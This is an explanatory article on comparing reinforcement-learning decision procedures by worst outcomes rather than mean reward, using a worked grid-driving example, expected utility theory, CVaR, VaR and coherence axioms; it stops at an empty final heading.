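# Evaluating decision procedures by tail outcomes and hazard avoidance rather than mean reward

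## What is being compared, and what does an average hide?

Evaluation by tail outcomes compares decision procedures by their worst results, either instead of or alongside their average results. A decision procedure is a rule that turns what an agent has observed so far into its next action, such as a program that steers a car or a protocol for adjusting a patient's dose each week. The usual way to compare two procedures is to try each one many times and average the reward. That is a poor guide when a few very bad results matter more than the average. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that when losses have a long tail, the mean does not summarise what people are worried about. Fields where such losses matter have long used other measures. Finance developed conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average outcome in a stated worst fraction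 of cases. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the US aviation regulator works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. An agent chooses actions, and its environment is everything that responds to them. Each action leads to a new situation and a number called the reward. An episode is one pass through a task from start to end, and the return is the total reward the agent collects during it. Many safety studies also keep a second total. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) add up reward and cost separately, where cost counts a simulated robot's violations of a safety rule. The worst outcomes are at the low end of a distribution of returns but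 the high end of a distribution of costs.

A policy is a fixed mapping from situations to actions. "Decision procedure" is a broader term because a procedure may also include a rule for learning. In that case, the mapping changes with experience and becomes a fixed policy only when training stops. A run is one complete training from scratch with its own random seed. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a learning algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each agent it produces to a single rat. One fast rat is only weak evidence that its subspecies is fast. Likewise, one safe policy shows that a learning procedure can produce safe policies, but is only weak evidence that it usually does.

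A hazard is a state or event that the evaluator has defined in advance as dangerous, whether or not harm follows. This distinction comes from safety engineering. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, requires that a hazard would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, but not in every environment. In its example, a chemical plant releases toxic material while the wind is carrying it away from people. The release is a hazard even though nobody is hurt. Leveson and Thomas also want hazards to be things the operator can influence, such as the release but not the wind.

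### Three sources of variation

Anyone who repeats a comparison of two learning procedures from scratch will get different numbers, for three separate reasons.

One source of variation is luck within an episode. The same policy, starting from the same place, may hit ice on one drive and not on the next. The policy may also draw its actions at random.

Another is the starting situation. Some episodes begin in harder places than others, and a policy may fail on those every time. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average success rate does not distinguish this from luck. Suppose one agent always fails on a particular tenth of its tasks and always succeeds on the rest, while another fails one time in ten on every task. Both succeed 90% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by taking the success rate p on each task and averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks. The first agent scores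 1, since every p is either 0 or 1, and the second scores 0.8² = 0.64 (both scores are calculated from their formula). An operator who can recognise the bad tenth can keep the first agent away from it, but this doesn't work for the second agent because it is equally likely to fail on every task.

The remaining source of variation is the training run. Patterson and colleagues trace differences between agents trained with the same algorithm to random initial settings, such as the starting weights of a neural network, and to the different streams of experience the agents then see. Differences in experience compound, because what an agent has learned affects what it does next and so what data it gets. This variation can reverse a conclusion. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs of reinforcement learning with the same objective, in which the measured behavioural effect was +0.046, −0.070 and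 +0.110. A researcher who had only the second run would have found an effect with the opposite sign to the other two. Three runs are too few to establish the typical effect, but they show that one run is not enough to establish even its sign.

These sources call for different remedies. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) considers an average score taken over R runs with S episodes each, assuming that runs are independent and that episodes are independent once the run is fixed. The variance of that average then has two parts:

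variance of the average = V(runs) / R + V(episodes) / (R × S)

Here V(runs) is the variance of the runs' own true means, and V(episodes) is the variance between episodes of a single run, averaged over runs. More episodes per run shrink only the second part. Only more training runs reduce V(runs)/R, however large S gets. In the paper's setting of ten runs and ten episodes, extra episodes helped little. V(episodes) combines the effects of luck and starting situation. To separate them, an evaluator has to repeat the same start several times, as Rabanser and colleagues do when they give an agent each task repeatedly.

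Which source matters depends on the question. A company about to deploy one finished policy can ignore V(runs) because its training run is over, but a researcher who recommends a learning algorithm to others cannot. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) therefore measures the bad tail both across training runs and across repeated trials of a fixed policy. In tests on simulated control tasks and 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

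### A short route and a detour

We can calculate all of this exactly in a small example. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) built a driving task on a grid to test a cautious planning method. A car has to reach a target cell, moving one cell at a time and always going where the agent sends it. The direct road takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells in a row, each with a 10% chance of a crash. A 26-step detour avoids all three.

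Each step subtracts 1 from the total reward. Reaching the goal adds 40, though the last step still subtracts 1. A crash subtracts 8 instead of the usual 1 and ends the episode.

The starting cell is fixed, and an agent that has settled on a route is a fixed policy, so the return varies only by chance within the episode, not with the starting situation or the training run. The detour involves no chance, so its return is always 40 − 26 = 14. The short route has four possible endings. The table assumes that the car enters the hazard cells at steps 3, 4 and 5.

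| Ending on the short route | Probability | Return | Probability × return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash in the first hazard cell | 0.1 = 0.100 | −2 − 8 = −10 | −1.000 |
| Crash in the second | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090 | −3 − 8 = −11 | −0.990 |
| Crash in the third | 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 | −4 − 8 = −12 | −0.972 |
| Goal | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 40 − 8 = 32 | +23.328 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 20.366 |

The total agrees with the mean of 20.4 that Löhr and colleagues report, which supports the assumption about the steps. The mean would be 20.6 if the hazard cells were one step nearer the start, and 20.1 if they were one step further from it.

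The short route has a higher mean return than the detour, 20.4 against 14, but it crashes in 27.1% of drives, compared with none on the detour. No drive on the short route returns anything close to the mean, because each returns either 32 or at most −10.

The mean includes the crashes, which lower the total by 2.962. But it weights each outcome only by its probability, so a rare disaster counts no more than a frequent nuisance with the same total loss. Compared with the detour, a successful drive on the short route gains 18 points and a crash loses 24 to 26. Weighted by probability, the gains come to 13.1 and the losses to 6.8, so the short route's mean is higher by about 6.3 points.

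The mean does reflect the severity of crashes. Each extra point of crash penalty lowers the short route's mean by 0.271, and the detour has the higher mean once the penalty rises from 8 to 32 (calculated from the same payoffs). But the mean does not capture the shape of the distribution. A hypothetical third route that never crashed and returned 20.366 on every drive would have the same mean as the short route.

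Rabanser and colleagues respond to the same problem by keeping safety out of their overall reliability score. They worry that an average over several qualities would make an agent look fine even if it behaved safely 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

The 10th percentile of returns is the value that 10% of episodes fall at or below. The short route has so few distinct returns that none splits the episodes at exactly 10%, so the convention is to take the lowest return at which the running total of probability reaches 10%. The lowest return, −12, occurs in 8.1% of episodes, and 17.1% return −11 or less, so the 10th percentile is −11. Löhr and colleagues define their quantiles in the same way, but on losses instead of returns.

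On the short route, the 5th percentile of return is −12 and the 27th is −10, but the 28th is 32. The median is also 32, so reporting the median would hide the crashes and make the route look even better than the mean does. Someone who picks the percentile after seeing the results can choose whether the crashes appear.

The worst case is the lowest possible return, which is −12 on the short route and 14 on the detour. It does not depend on how likely that return is, so the short route's worst case would still be −12 if each hazard cell carried a crash risk of one in a million.

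The tail is the worst part of the distribution, but the term means little until someone states how much of the distribution it covers. The worst 10% of episodes on the short route consists of all the crashes in the third cell (8.1%) and some of those in the second (1.9%). A crash in the third cell scores lower than one in the first only because the car has been penalized for two more steps, even though it got closer to the goal. The important difference on this route is between crashing and arriving, not between one crash and another. Entering a hazard also doesn't always lead to harm, since every drive on the short route enters at least one hazard cell and nearly three-quarters still reach the goal.

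### The same gap in measured results

Tetteh and Fleming start with a similar invented case, in which a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its ten worst episodes average 100.

They then tested real policies, training five standard algorithms that try to keep average cost within a budget on simulated navigation tasks and running each final policy for 100 episodes. In all nine reported combinations of algorithm and task, the worst 10% of episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Every episode had a new layout and the policies did not randomise their actions, so much of the spread in cost between episodes probably reflects the starting situation.

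However, only one of the nine, CPO (constrained policy optimisation) on the task *PointGoal1*, was safe on average but unsafe in the tail. Its mean cost was 19 and its worst tenth averaged 139, but it barely did the task. The other eight exceeded the budget on mean cost, so the mean was enough to reveal a problem, but it did not show how bad the bad episodes were. On *PointGoal1*, the algorithms FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian had nearly equal mean costs, 52 and 55, but their worst tenths averaged 134 and 229.

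A spacecraft study offers a closer parallel to the two routes. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy trained only to maximize mean return with one trained under an added penalty on variance. The first had the higher mean, but 12.9% of its evaluations ended with a negative return, which the paper counts as a mission loss, compared with 7.5% for the second. Its worst return in 12,000 evaluations was −22.6, compared with −14.8 for the second. The percentages pool three training runs, so they alone can't show whether the three policies were equally risky or one was much riskier than the others. The policy trained with the variance penalty had a mean return about a quarter lower. On the grid, the detour's mean is about 31% lower than the short route's, but the detour eliminates crashes.

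## When is average return the right basis for choice?

The short route crashes in 27.1% of drives, but a driver who takes it for its higher mean is not necessarily making a mistake. *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954; first published in 1738) opens with the rule mathematicians had long accepted for calculating a mean gain. Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the usefulness of the money, its utility, instead of the money itself, since a coin matters more to a poor man than to a rich one. Expected utility theory grew out of this idea and provides the best argument for judging decisions by a mean.

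### The argument from preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) did not assume that anyone should care about averages. They started from preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, and imposed four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
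- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions.

They proved that an agent whose preferences meet all four acts as if it assigned each outcome a utility and chose the lottery with the highest mean utility. The converse is also true. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as on a temperature scale.

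The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to find these utilities by offering someone gambles. On the grid, we can treat the three kinds of crash as one outcome with utility 0 and give arrival by the short route utility 1. Suppose the driver can choose between the detour and a gamble that ends in either arrival by the short route or a crash. The detour's utility is the chance of arrival that would make the driver indifferent between the two. The short route offers a 72.9% chance, so a driver whose indifference point is above 72.9% should take the detour. Using return as utility puts that point at 58%, because the detour's return (14) is 58% of the way from the average return for a crash (−10.9) to the return for arriving by the short route (32).

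Someone who dislikes risk can therefore accept the theorem and still avoid the hazards. The dislike goes into the utility function. A common choice is exponential utility, u(x) = −exp(−a·x), where x is the return of the whole episode and a larger coefficient a means a stronger dislike of risk. The detour has the higher mean utility when

0.729·exp(−18a) + 0.1·exp(24a) + 0.09·exp(25a) + 0.081·exp(26a) > 1

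The exponents contain the differences between the detour's 14 and the four possible returns of the short route. The two sides are equal at a ≈ 0.0304. A driver with that coefficient minds losing a point nearly four times as much on a trip that returns −12 as on one that returns 32. With a = 0.01, the short route is as good as a guaranteed return of 18.4, so the driver takes it. With a = 0.05, it is only as good as a guaranteed 9.7, so the driver takes the detour.

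The theorem assigns utility to whole episodes, whereas reinforcement learning usually adds up a reward at each step, which requires a further assumption. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is the claim that any goal can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which preferences make this true when the reward for a step may depend only on that step. The preferences must satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, about time. In the simplest case, without discounting, the fifth axiom requires that if two possible episodes are equally likely and an extra step is added to the start of one of them, the agent does not care which one gets it.

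For a driver with exponential utility, a delay hurts more on a trip that will end in a crash. Her preferences meet the original four axioms, but no sum of per-step rewards can represent them. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly concludes that a plain sum is enough only if preferences are additive as well as meeting the four axioms, and that the more general case also needs a multiplier on later rewards. For a driver with a = 0.03, each ordinary step would multiply the value of everything after it by exp(0.03), or about 1.03.

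Bowling and colleagues give another example, in which an agent wants a high mean return but is penalised for variance. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, and then chooses a reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent does best by choosing the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. A reward that does not depend on the first draw cannot produce this behaviour. Including the first draw in the description of the situation fixes the problem.

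Mean return is therefore the right score for an evaluator who accepts the axioms and values a point of return equally in good and bad episodes. Rewards written by engineers often don't meet the second condition.

### Rewards that only approximate value

If the car on the grid carried passengers, the points lost in a crash would understate the harm. Averaging more episodes would estimate the average score more precisely but wouldn't correct this error. One remedy is to raise the crash penalty, but someone then has to decide how many steps of delay are as bad as one injury.

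People may not have settled how much return they would give up to avoid a crash. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that expressing a goal as a reward rules out values that people cannot rank against each other, and values that have no common scale. Such values violate completeness, the requirement that any two options can be compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many theorists do not think rationality requires completeness, though most require that someone could fill the gaps in their preferences without contradiction. An evaluator who can't yet specify the trade-off has good reason to report return and crashes separately.

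### Repetition and ruin

Another defence of the mean is based on the long run. Suppose the car makes many independent trips and a crash only loses it the points in the table. On a single trip, the short route scores less than the detour 27.1% of the time. Over ten trips, its total is lower than the detour's 140 about 10% of the time. Over 100 trips, its expected total is 2,037 against the detour's 1,400, and its total is lower only if the car crashes on about 42 or more trips, which has a probability of less than one in a thousand (all calculated from the route's payoffs).

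This defence depends on the agent surviving to make the later trips. If the first crash destroys the car, the expected number of successful trips is 0.729/0.271, or about 2.7. Those trips earn about 86 points and the crash subtracts about 11, so the expected total is about 75, compared with 1,400 for the detour.

Using the mean is reasonable here, but averaging over single trips is a mistake because each decision affects all later trips. An agent that maximised its expected total over 100 planned trips, with destruction ending all remaining trips, would take the detour for the first 98. With two trips left, it would switch to the short route, which gives an expected total of 35.2, compared with 34.4 for one detour followed by one short trip. The evaluator therefore needs to make the episode long enough to include the trips that a crash would prevent.

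Repetition doesn't correct wrong probabilities either. If the crash risk in each hazard cell were 21% instead of 10%, the short route would average about 10.3 per trip, or around 1,030 over a hundred trips, and more trips would only make it more certain to earn less than the detour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes that long-run arguments have fallen somewhat out of favour among philosophers, who now rely more on the axioms. A hospital or a taxi fleet can still use long-run arguments if it has many roughly independent cases and no single failure would close it down.

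### Rival rules

Several older rules give bad outcomes more influence than the mean does. The simplest is Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which compares options by their worst cases and so picks the detour. Because the rule ignores probabilities, a driver who followed it would add 18 steps to every trip to avoid even a tiny risk of a crash. That is hard to defend when the probabilities are known.

A. D. Roy's *safety-first* rule (1952) does use them. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012), in *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, describe it as minimising the probability of disaster, meaning a result below a level fixed in advance. If any negative return counts as a disaster, the short route has a 27.1% chance of one and the detour has none. But if anything below 15 is a disaster, perhaps because of a deadline, the detour fails every time and the short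 route becomes the safer choice. The rule treats all results below the level as equally bad, which Jansen et al. (2000), in *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk*, consider reasonable when the level marks the limit of survival.

Investors often apply the rule using the mean and standard deviation. If returns follow a normal distribution, the chance of falling below zero depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation. Pav (2015), in *Safety Third*, shows that Roy's rule then agrees with the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk, and adapts the rule to returns that are not normal. The adjustment would matter on the grid, because a normal distribution with the short route's mean and standard deviation (19.1) would put the chance of a negative return at 14%, about half the true figure.

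Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* keeps all the outcomes and changes the weights. Expected utility can be written as the worst outcome plus a series of possible improvements, each multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak passes these probabilities through a function r that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. With r(p) = p², the short route is worth

−12 + 0.919²·1 + 0.829²·1 + 0.729²·42 = 11.9

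This is less than the detour's 14, even though utility is just the return itself. With r(p) = p, the same formula gives the ordinary mean, 20.4. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) uses a closely related family that reweights returns directly. Unlike CVaR, which depends only on the tail, these rules can depend on the whole distribution.

The remaining rules apply when the agent doesn't know the probabilities. An agent that has entered a hazard cell eight times without crashing might estimate the risk as zero, but if the true risk were 10% per visit, eight safe visits in a row would still happen 43% of the time. Expected utility theory can still apply, because its probabilities can be degrees of belief instead of measured frequencies. However, the agent may have no good reason to choose one set of beliefs over another.

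Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) therefore let the agent use a set of probability distributions, which Löhr and colleagues call a credal set. The agent calculates each option's mean utility under every distribution in the set and chooses the option whose lowest mean is highest. Löhr and colleagues build their sets from data, including every crash risk that makes the observations at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting risk does. After k visits to a cell without a crash, the highest risk in the set is 1 − 0.15^(1/k), or 21% for eight visits.

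If the detour is known to be safe and the rule applies to mean return, the agent takes the detour after eight visits, because the short route's lowest plausible mean is 10.3 and the detour's is 14. The two means are equal when the short route's risk per cell is about 16.6%. After 11 crash-free visits, the highest plausible risk falls below that level, and the agent takes the short route from then on. This caution fades with evidence, whereas under Wald's rule the agent would avoid the short route as long as a crash was possible.

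Leonard Savage's *minimax regret* rule defines regret as the shortfall between what an option yields and what the agent could have achieved had it known the true state of the world. The agent chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. With risks between 0 and 21% still plausible, the short route's largest regret is 14 − 10.3 = 3.7 points. The detour's is 32 − 14 = 18 points, which occurs if the hazard cells are safe. The agent therefore takes the short route, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule led to the detour on the same evidence. The result depends on what counts as a state. If the states are the actual endings of the trip instead of the crash risks, the short route's largest regret is 26, because an agent that crashes in the third cell gets −12 when it could have had 14. The detour's is still 18, so the agent takes the detour.

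| Rule | Quantity compared | Short route | Detour | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean return | Mean, higher is better | 20.4 | 14 | Short route |
| Maximin | Worst return | −12 | 14 | Detour |
| Safety-first | Chance of a negative return | 27.1% | 0% | Detour |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | Weighted mean | 11.9 | 14 | Detour |
| Maximin over crash risks of 0–21% | Lowest mean | 10.3 | 14 | Detour |
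| Minimax regret over crash risks of 0–21% | Largest regret | 3.7 | 18 | Short route |

### What tail criteria give up

Choosing by the tail gives up independence, a property of the mean under which adding the same chance of the same outcome to two plans doesn't change the preference between them. For example, the 10% CVaR, the average return of the worst 10% of episodes, is −11.8 for the short route and 14 for the detour, which clearly favors the detour. If there is also a 10% chance that the car breaks down before the routes divide, for a return of −20, breakdowns fill the whole of the worst 10%, and the two plans tie with a CVaR of −20.

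The preference can also reverse. Mirzanejad and colleagues compare a cautious plan, which returns 20 with probability 99% and −110 otherwise, with an aggressive one, which returns 40 with probability 90% and −100 otherwise. The aggressive plan has the higher mean, 26 against 18.7, but the cautious plan has a much better 10% CVaR, 7 against −100. If both plans also have a 10% chance of an early failure that returns −105, the cautious plan's CVaR becomes −105.45 and the aggressive plan's becomes −105, so the aggressive plan now has the better CVaR (calculated from their payoffs).

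Limits on risk have the same problem. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one total while keeping the mean of another within bounds can violate independence. For example, suppose a driver wants the highest mean return with a crash probability of at most 10%. She takes the detour because the short route has a 27% chance of a crash. But if there is only a 30% chance that she will have to make the trip at all, planning to take the short route carries a crash probability of 8.1%. That is within the limit, so she now chooses the short route for its higher mean return.

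The breakdown example also raises a second objection, about time. At home, the driver finds the two plans tied on CVaR, so she breaks the tie with the mean and plans the short route. Once the car has passed the point where it might have broken down, the comparison is again −11.8 against 14, and the same criterion now favours the detour, even though she had already allowed for getting this far without a breakdown. This is called *time inconsistency*: the driver may not want to carry out a plan she chose by CVaR at the start. Expected utility avoids it because removing outcomes that have become impossible does not change the order of the rest.

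Peter Hammond (1988) turned this into a general argument. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarises his proof as showing that people who do not maximise expected utility will either be inconsistent over time or let something other than consequences affect their choices. The forum post *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* replies that rejecting independence does not by itself make anyone inconsistent. Whether the driver is inconsistent depends largely on what she does when she reaches the junction.

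She could choose a plan at home and keep to it. Mirzanejad and colleagues call this *resolute* planning: the agent chooses one policy at the start and judges it by the distribution of total returns. This suits a fleet operator, who is responsible for complete trips and can program the cars in advance. It is less attractive to the driver at the junction who, because of a breakdown that didn't happen, accepts a 27.1% chance of crashing. Such a plan needs some way to stop her from abandoning it later.

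Alternatively, she could apply the risk measure at every stage, working backwards from the end of the trip. She would then plan at home to take the detour, and would take it when she reached the junction. This nested measure is consistent over time, but it is no longer the CVaR of the whole trip. If each hazard cell has a 5% crash risk, the worst 10% of outcomes at the last cell is half crash and half arrival, averaging 10. At the middle cell, half of the worst 10% is a crash at −11 and half is that 10, which gives −0.5. The same step at the first cell gives −5.25. The ordinary 10% CVaR of the whole route is −11.4, so the nested figure makes the route look much safer. With a 10% crash risk per cell, the nested figure is −12, slightly worse than the ordinary −11.8. An operator who has promised a certain CVaR per trip can't get that figure from the nested value.

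Exponential utility avoids both objections. It is an expected utility, so it obeys independence, and Mirzanejad and colleagues note that it still allows planning by working backwards. But it can describe fewer attitudes to risk. In the *Allais paradox*, many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Expected utility can't fit both choices with any utility function, because the two pairs differ only in an 89% chance that both options in a pair share, worth a million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Risk-weighted utility can fit them. Defenders of expected utility regard the pattern as a mistake, while Buchak regards it as a reasonable concern with how outcomes are spread.

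For a single agent that must plan and act over many steps, the consistency argument is a strong reason to prefer expected utility, provided the utilities give proper weight to the harm of a crash. The argument is weaker for an organisation that approves a finished policy once, because it never applies the criterion again.

### Choosing and reporting

Most of these difficulties apply to a criterion, meaning a rule for choosing between options, rather than a diagnostic, which only describes what happened. For example, we can report that the worst 10% of drives on the short route average −11.8 without using that number to choose a route, so the report can't violate independence or conflict with a later choice. A diagnostic still needs a clear definition of the tail and enough relevant episodes to estimate it.

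Even someone who accepts von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms needs more than the mean return. The two drivers with a = 0.01 and a = 0.05 agree about every probability and payoff on the grid, but they choose different routes. Neither could work out her choice from the figures 20.4 and 14 alone. Given the distribution of returns, each can apply her own utility function, and a reader who thinks the crash penalty is too low can replace it. A few tail figures give less information than the full distribution, but they show whether the mean leaves out something that would change the decision.

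Whether CVaR is a diagnostic or a criterion depends on how people use it. A company that publishes the 10% CVaR of five policies is reporting a diagnostic. If it then deploys the policy with the highest CVaR, it is using CVaR as a criterion, and a 10% chance of breakdown shared by all five policies could change which one it deploys.

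## Which numbers describe the bad outcomes?

Evaluators mostly describe bad outcomes with one of five measures: the worst case, a low percentile, the probability of falling below a threshold, CVaR, or the mean minus a multiple of the spread. These can rank the same procedures in different orders. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested eight language models on collecting records from a simulated data service that produced errors, duplicates and misleading rows. Each model made 50 runs, and each run scored between 0 and 1 depending on how well the submitted records matched the true ones. Two of the models had almost the same mean:

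| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Lowest score | 0.00 | 0.787 |
| Average of the worst 20% of runs | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Share of runs that reached 0.9 | 72% | 60% |

GPT-5 is the better choice for someone who throws away any result below 0.9, while Claude Haiku 4.5 is better for someone who can repair a slightly incomplete result but not an empty one.

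### The worst case and the observed minimum

On the grid, we know each route's true worst case because we know the rules. In most tests, the evaluator has only the observed minimum, the lowest return in the episodes that were run. This can never be lower than the true worst case, and it tends to fall as the evaluator adds episodes. Five drives on the short route have a 21% chance of all arriving. If they all do, the observed minimum is 32, which looks better than the detour's 14. Two observed minima are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of episodes.

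A minimum also depends on very few episodes. GPT-5's minimum of 0.00 comes from at most two of its 50 runs. Its ten worst runs average 0.720, so their scores add up to 7.2. If three of them had scored zero, the other seven would need to average more than 1, which is impossible.

Even ranking options by their true worst case can favour the more dangerous one, because the worst case doesn't reflect probability. Of the two plans from Mirzanejad and colleagues, the aggressive one has the better worst case (−100 against −110), but its disasters are ten times as frequent.

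### Percentiles and threshold probabilities

A percentile is the return that a chosen share of episodes fall at or below. The short route's 10th percentile, for example, is −11. Banks use a percentile of losses called *value at risk*, or VaR. We can also choose a return and calculate the share of episodes below it, which is a threshold probability. For example, 27.1% of drives had a negative return.

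Neither the 10th percentile nor the probability of a negative return reflects how bad the outcomes beyond the cut-off are. Suppose a crash in the third hazard cell returned −1,000 instead of −12. The two measures would stay at −11 and 27.1%, but the 10% CVaR would fall from −11.8 to about −812. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* makes the same criticism of VaR.

The threshold probability has one advantage over the percentile because the threshold can come from outside the data, such as a legal limit or the point at which a company runs out of money. The threshold probability also satisfies the independence axiom, unlike CVaR, because it is the mean of a variable that is 1 below the threshold and 0 elsewhere. But it counts a narrow miss as much as a large one. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below 0.9 in 40% of its runs but never below 0.787.

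### Three ways to calculate CVaR

CVaR, which finance also calls *expected shortfall*, averages the whole tail instead of reporting the value at its edge. For the worst 10% of drives on the short route, which are all crashes in the second or third hazard cell, this gives:

(0.081 × −12 + 0.019 × −11) / 0.1 = −11.81

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use a common shorthand that defines CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the percentile. This agrees with our definition if returns vary continuously, but the two can differ a lot when many episodes have the same return. The 30th percentile of the short route is 32, its highest return, so the shorthand averages every drive and gives a 30% CVaR of 20.4, while the worst 30% of drives average −6.8. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* uses the same definition as we do, which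 counts only enough of the tied episodes at the boundary to make up the chosen percentage.

The second method comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. For a return R and a worst fraction α, it finds CVaR by trying different thresholds v:

CVaR = the maximum over v of { v − E[max(v − R, 0)] / α }

Here E stands for the mean. The second term takes the average shortfall below v, counting returns above v as zero, and divides it by α. For the short route with α = 0.1:

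- v = −12 gives −12, because no return is lower.
- v = −11 gives −11 − 0.081/0.1 = −11.81.
- v = −10 gives −10 − (0.081 × 2 + 0.09 × 1)/0.1 = −12.52.

The maximum is at v = −11, which is the 10th percentile, and the maximum value is the CVaR, so one calculation gives both. Once v is fixed, the expression in braces is an ordinary mean, so a training program can adjust the policy and v together using methods designed for means. With v fixed, the formula would give an expected utility, but the best v changes with the distribution, so CVaR can violate independence.

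The third method, the dual form, defines CVaR as the lowest mean return an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes without multiplying any of them by more than 1/α. For the 10% CVaR, that limit is a factor of ten. On the short route, the adversary raises the probability of −12 from 8.1% to 81% and assigns the remaining 19% to −11, which gives a mean of −11.81.

CVaR therefore gives some protection against wrong probabilities, but not when the estimated probability is zero, because multiplying zero by ten leaves it at zero. If an agent has never recorded a crash and estimates the risk as zero, its estimated CVaR doesn't include crashes. In the experiment by Löhr and colleagues, an agent that planned by CVaR with estimated probabilities drove into the hazard cells for this reason. The credal sets described earlier avoid this problem.

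CVaR may also fail to worsen when disasters become more common, if they already fill the tail. Suppose the crash risk in the first hazard cell doubled to 20%. The short route's overall crash rate would rise from 27.1% to 35.2%, and its mean return would fall from 20.4 to 17.0. But the 10% CVaR of its return would improve slightly, from −11.81 to −11.72, because more cars would crash in the first cell and fewer would reach the third, where a crash scores two points lower. Löhr and colleagues have to allow for this effect when they search for the worst plausible crash risks.

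### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. In terms of losses, where a higher figure means more risk, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one plan loses at least as much as another in every circumstance, its risk is at least as high.
- Translation: adding a certain loss of 5 to a plan raises its risk by 5.
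- Homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two plans together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR has all four, but VaR lacks subadditivity. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard example, two bonds that each have an independent 3% chance of default. Suppose an investor can put 100 into one bond or 50 into each, and a bond that defaults is worthless. At the 5% level, a single bond has a VaR of zero, because 3% is less than 5%. With two bonds, the chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.97² = 5.9%, so the VaR is 50. An investor who minimised VaR would therefore put everything into one bond. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 60 for one bond and 50.9 for two (amounts calculated for this example), so an investor who minimised CVaR would split the money. The same figures apply to a firm that can send 100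 parcels in one van or 50 in each of two, if each van has an independent 3% chance of a crash that destroys its load.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Expected Shortfall* claims that any sensible set of axioms would require a measure to be subadditive. Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity re–examined*, reply that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, so this problem alone is no reason to choose something more complicated. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* concedes that VaR is subadditive when losses follow a normal distribution. But outcomes on a road with hazard cells look much more like the bonds than like a normal distribution, because most drives go well, a few go very badly, and few fall in between. The financial evidence therefore offers little reassurance about using VaR to test agents that either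 crash or arrive.

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced VaR at 99% with expected shortfall (CVaR) at 97.5%, the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For a normal distribution, the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations from the mean, so the change has the most effect when losses have a heavier tail. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) describes CVaR as the smallest coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses and is never below the VaR at the same level.

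Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that robotics needs axioms of this kind too. Their axioms lead to *distortion risk metrics*, which reweight outcomes according to their rank from best to worst. This family includes CVaR and the rank-based rules that Mirzanejad and colleagues use. Subadditivity is probably the least important of the four properties for someone comparing single trips by a single robot, but it matters more to a fleet operator, who must add up the risks of many vehicles. Monotonicity matters to everyone, because a measure without it can give a policy a worse score when its outcomes improve.

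### The mean minus a multiple of the spread

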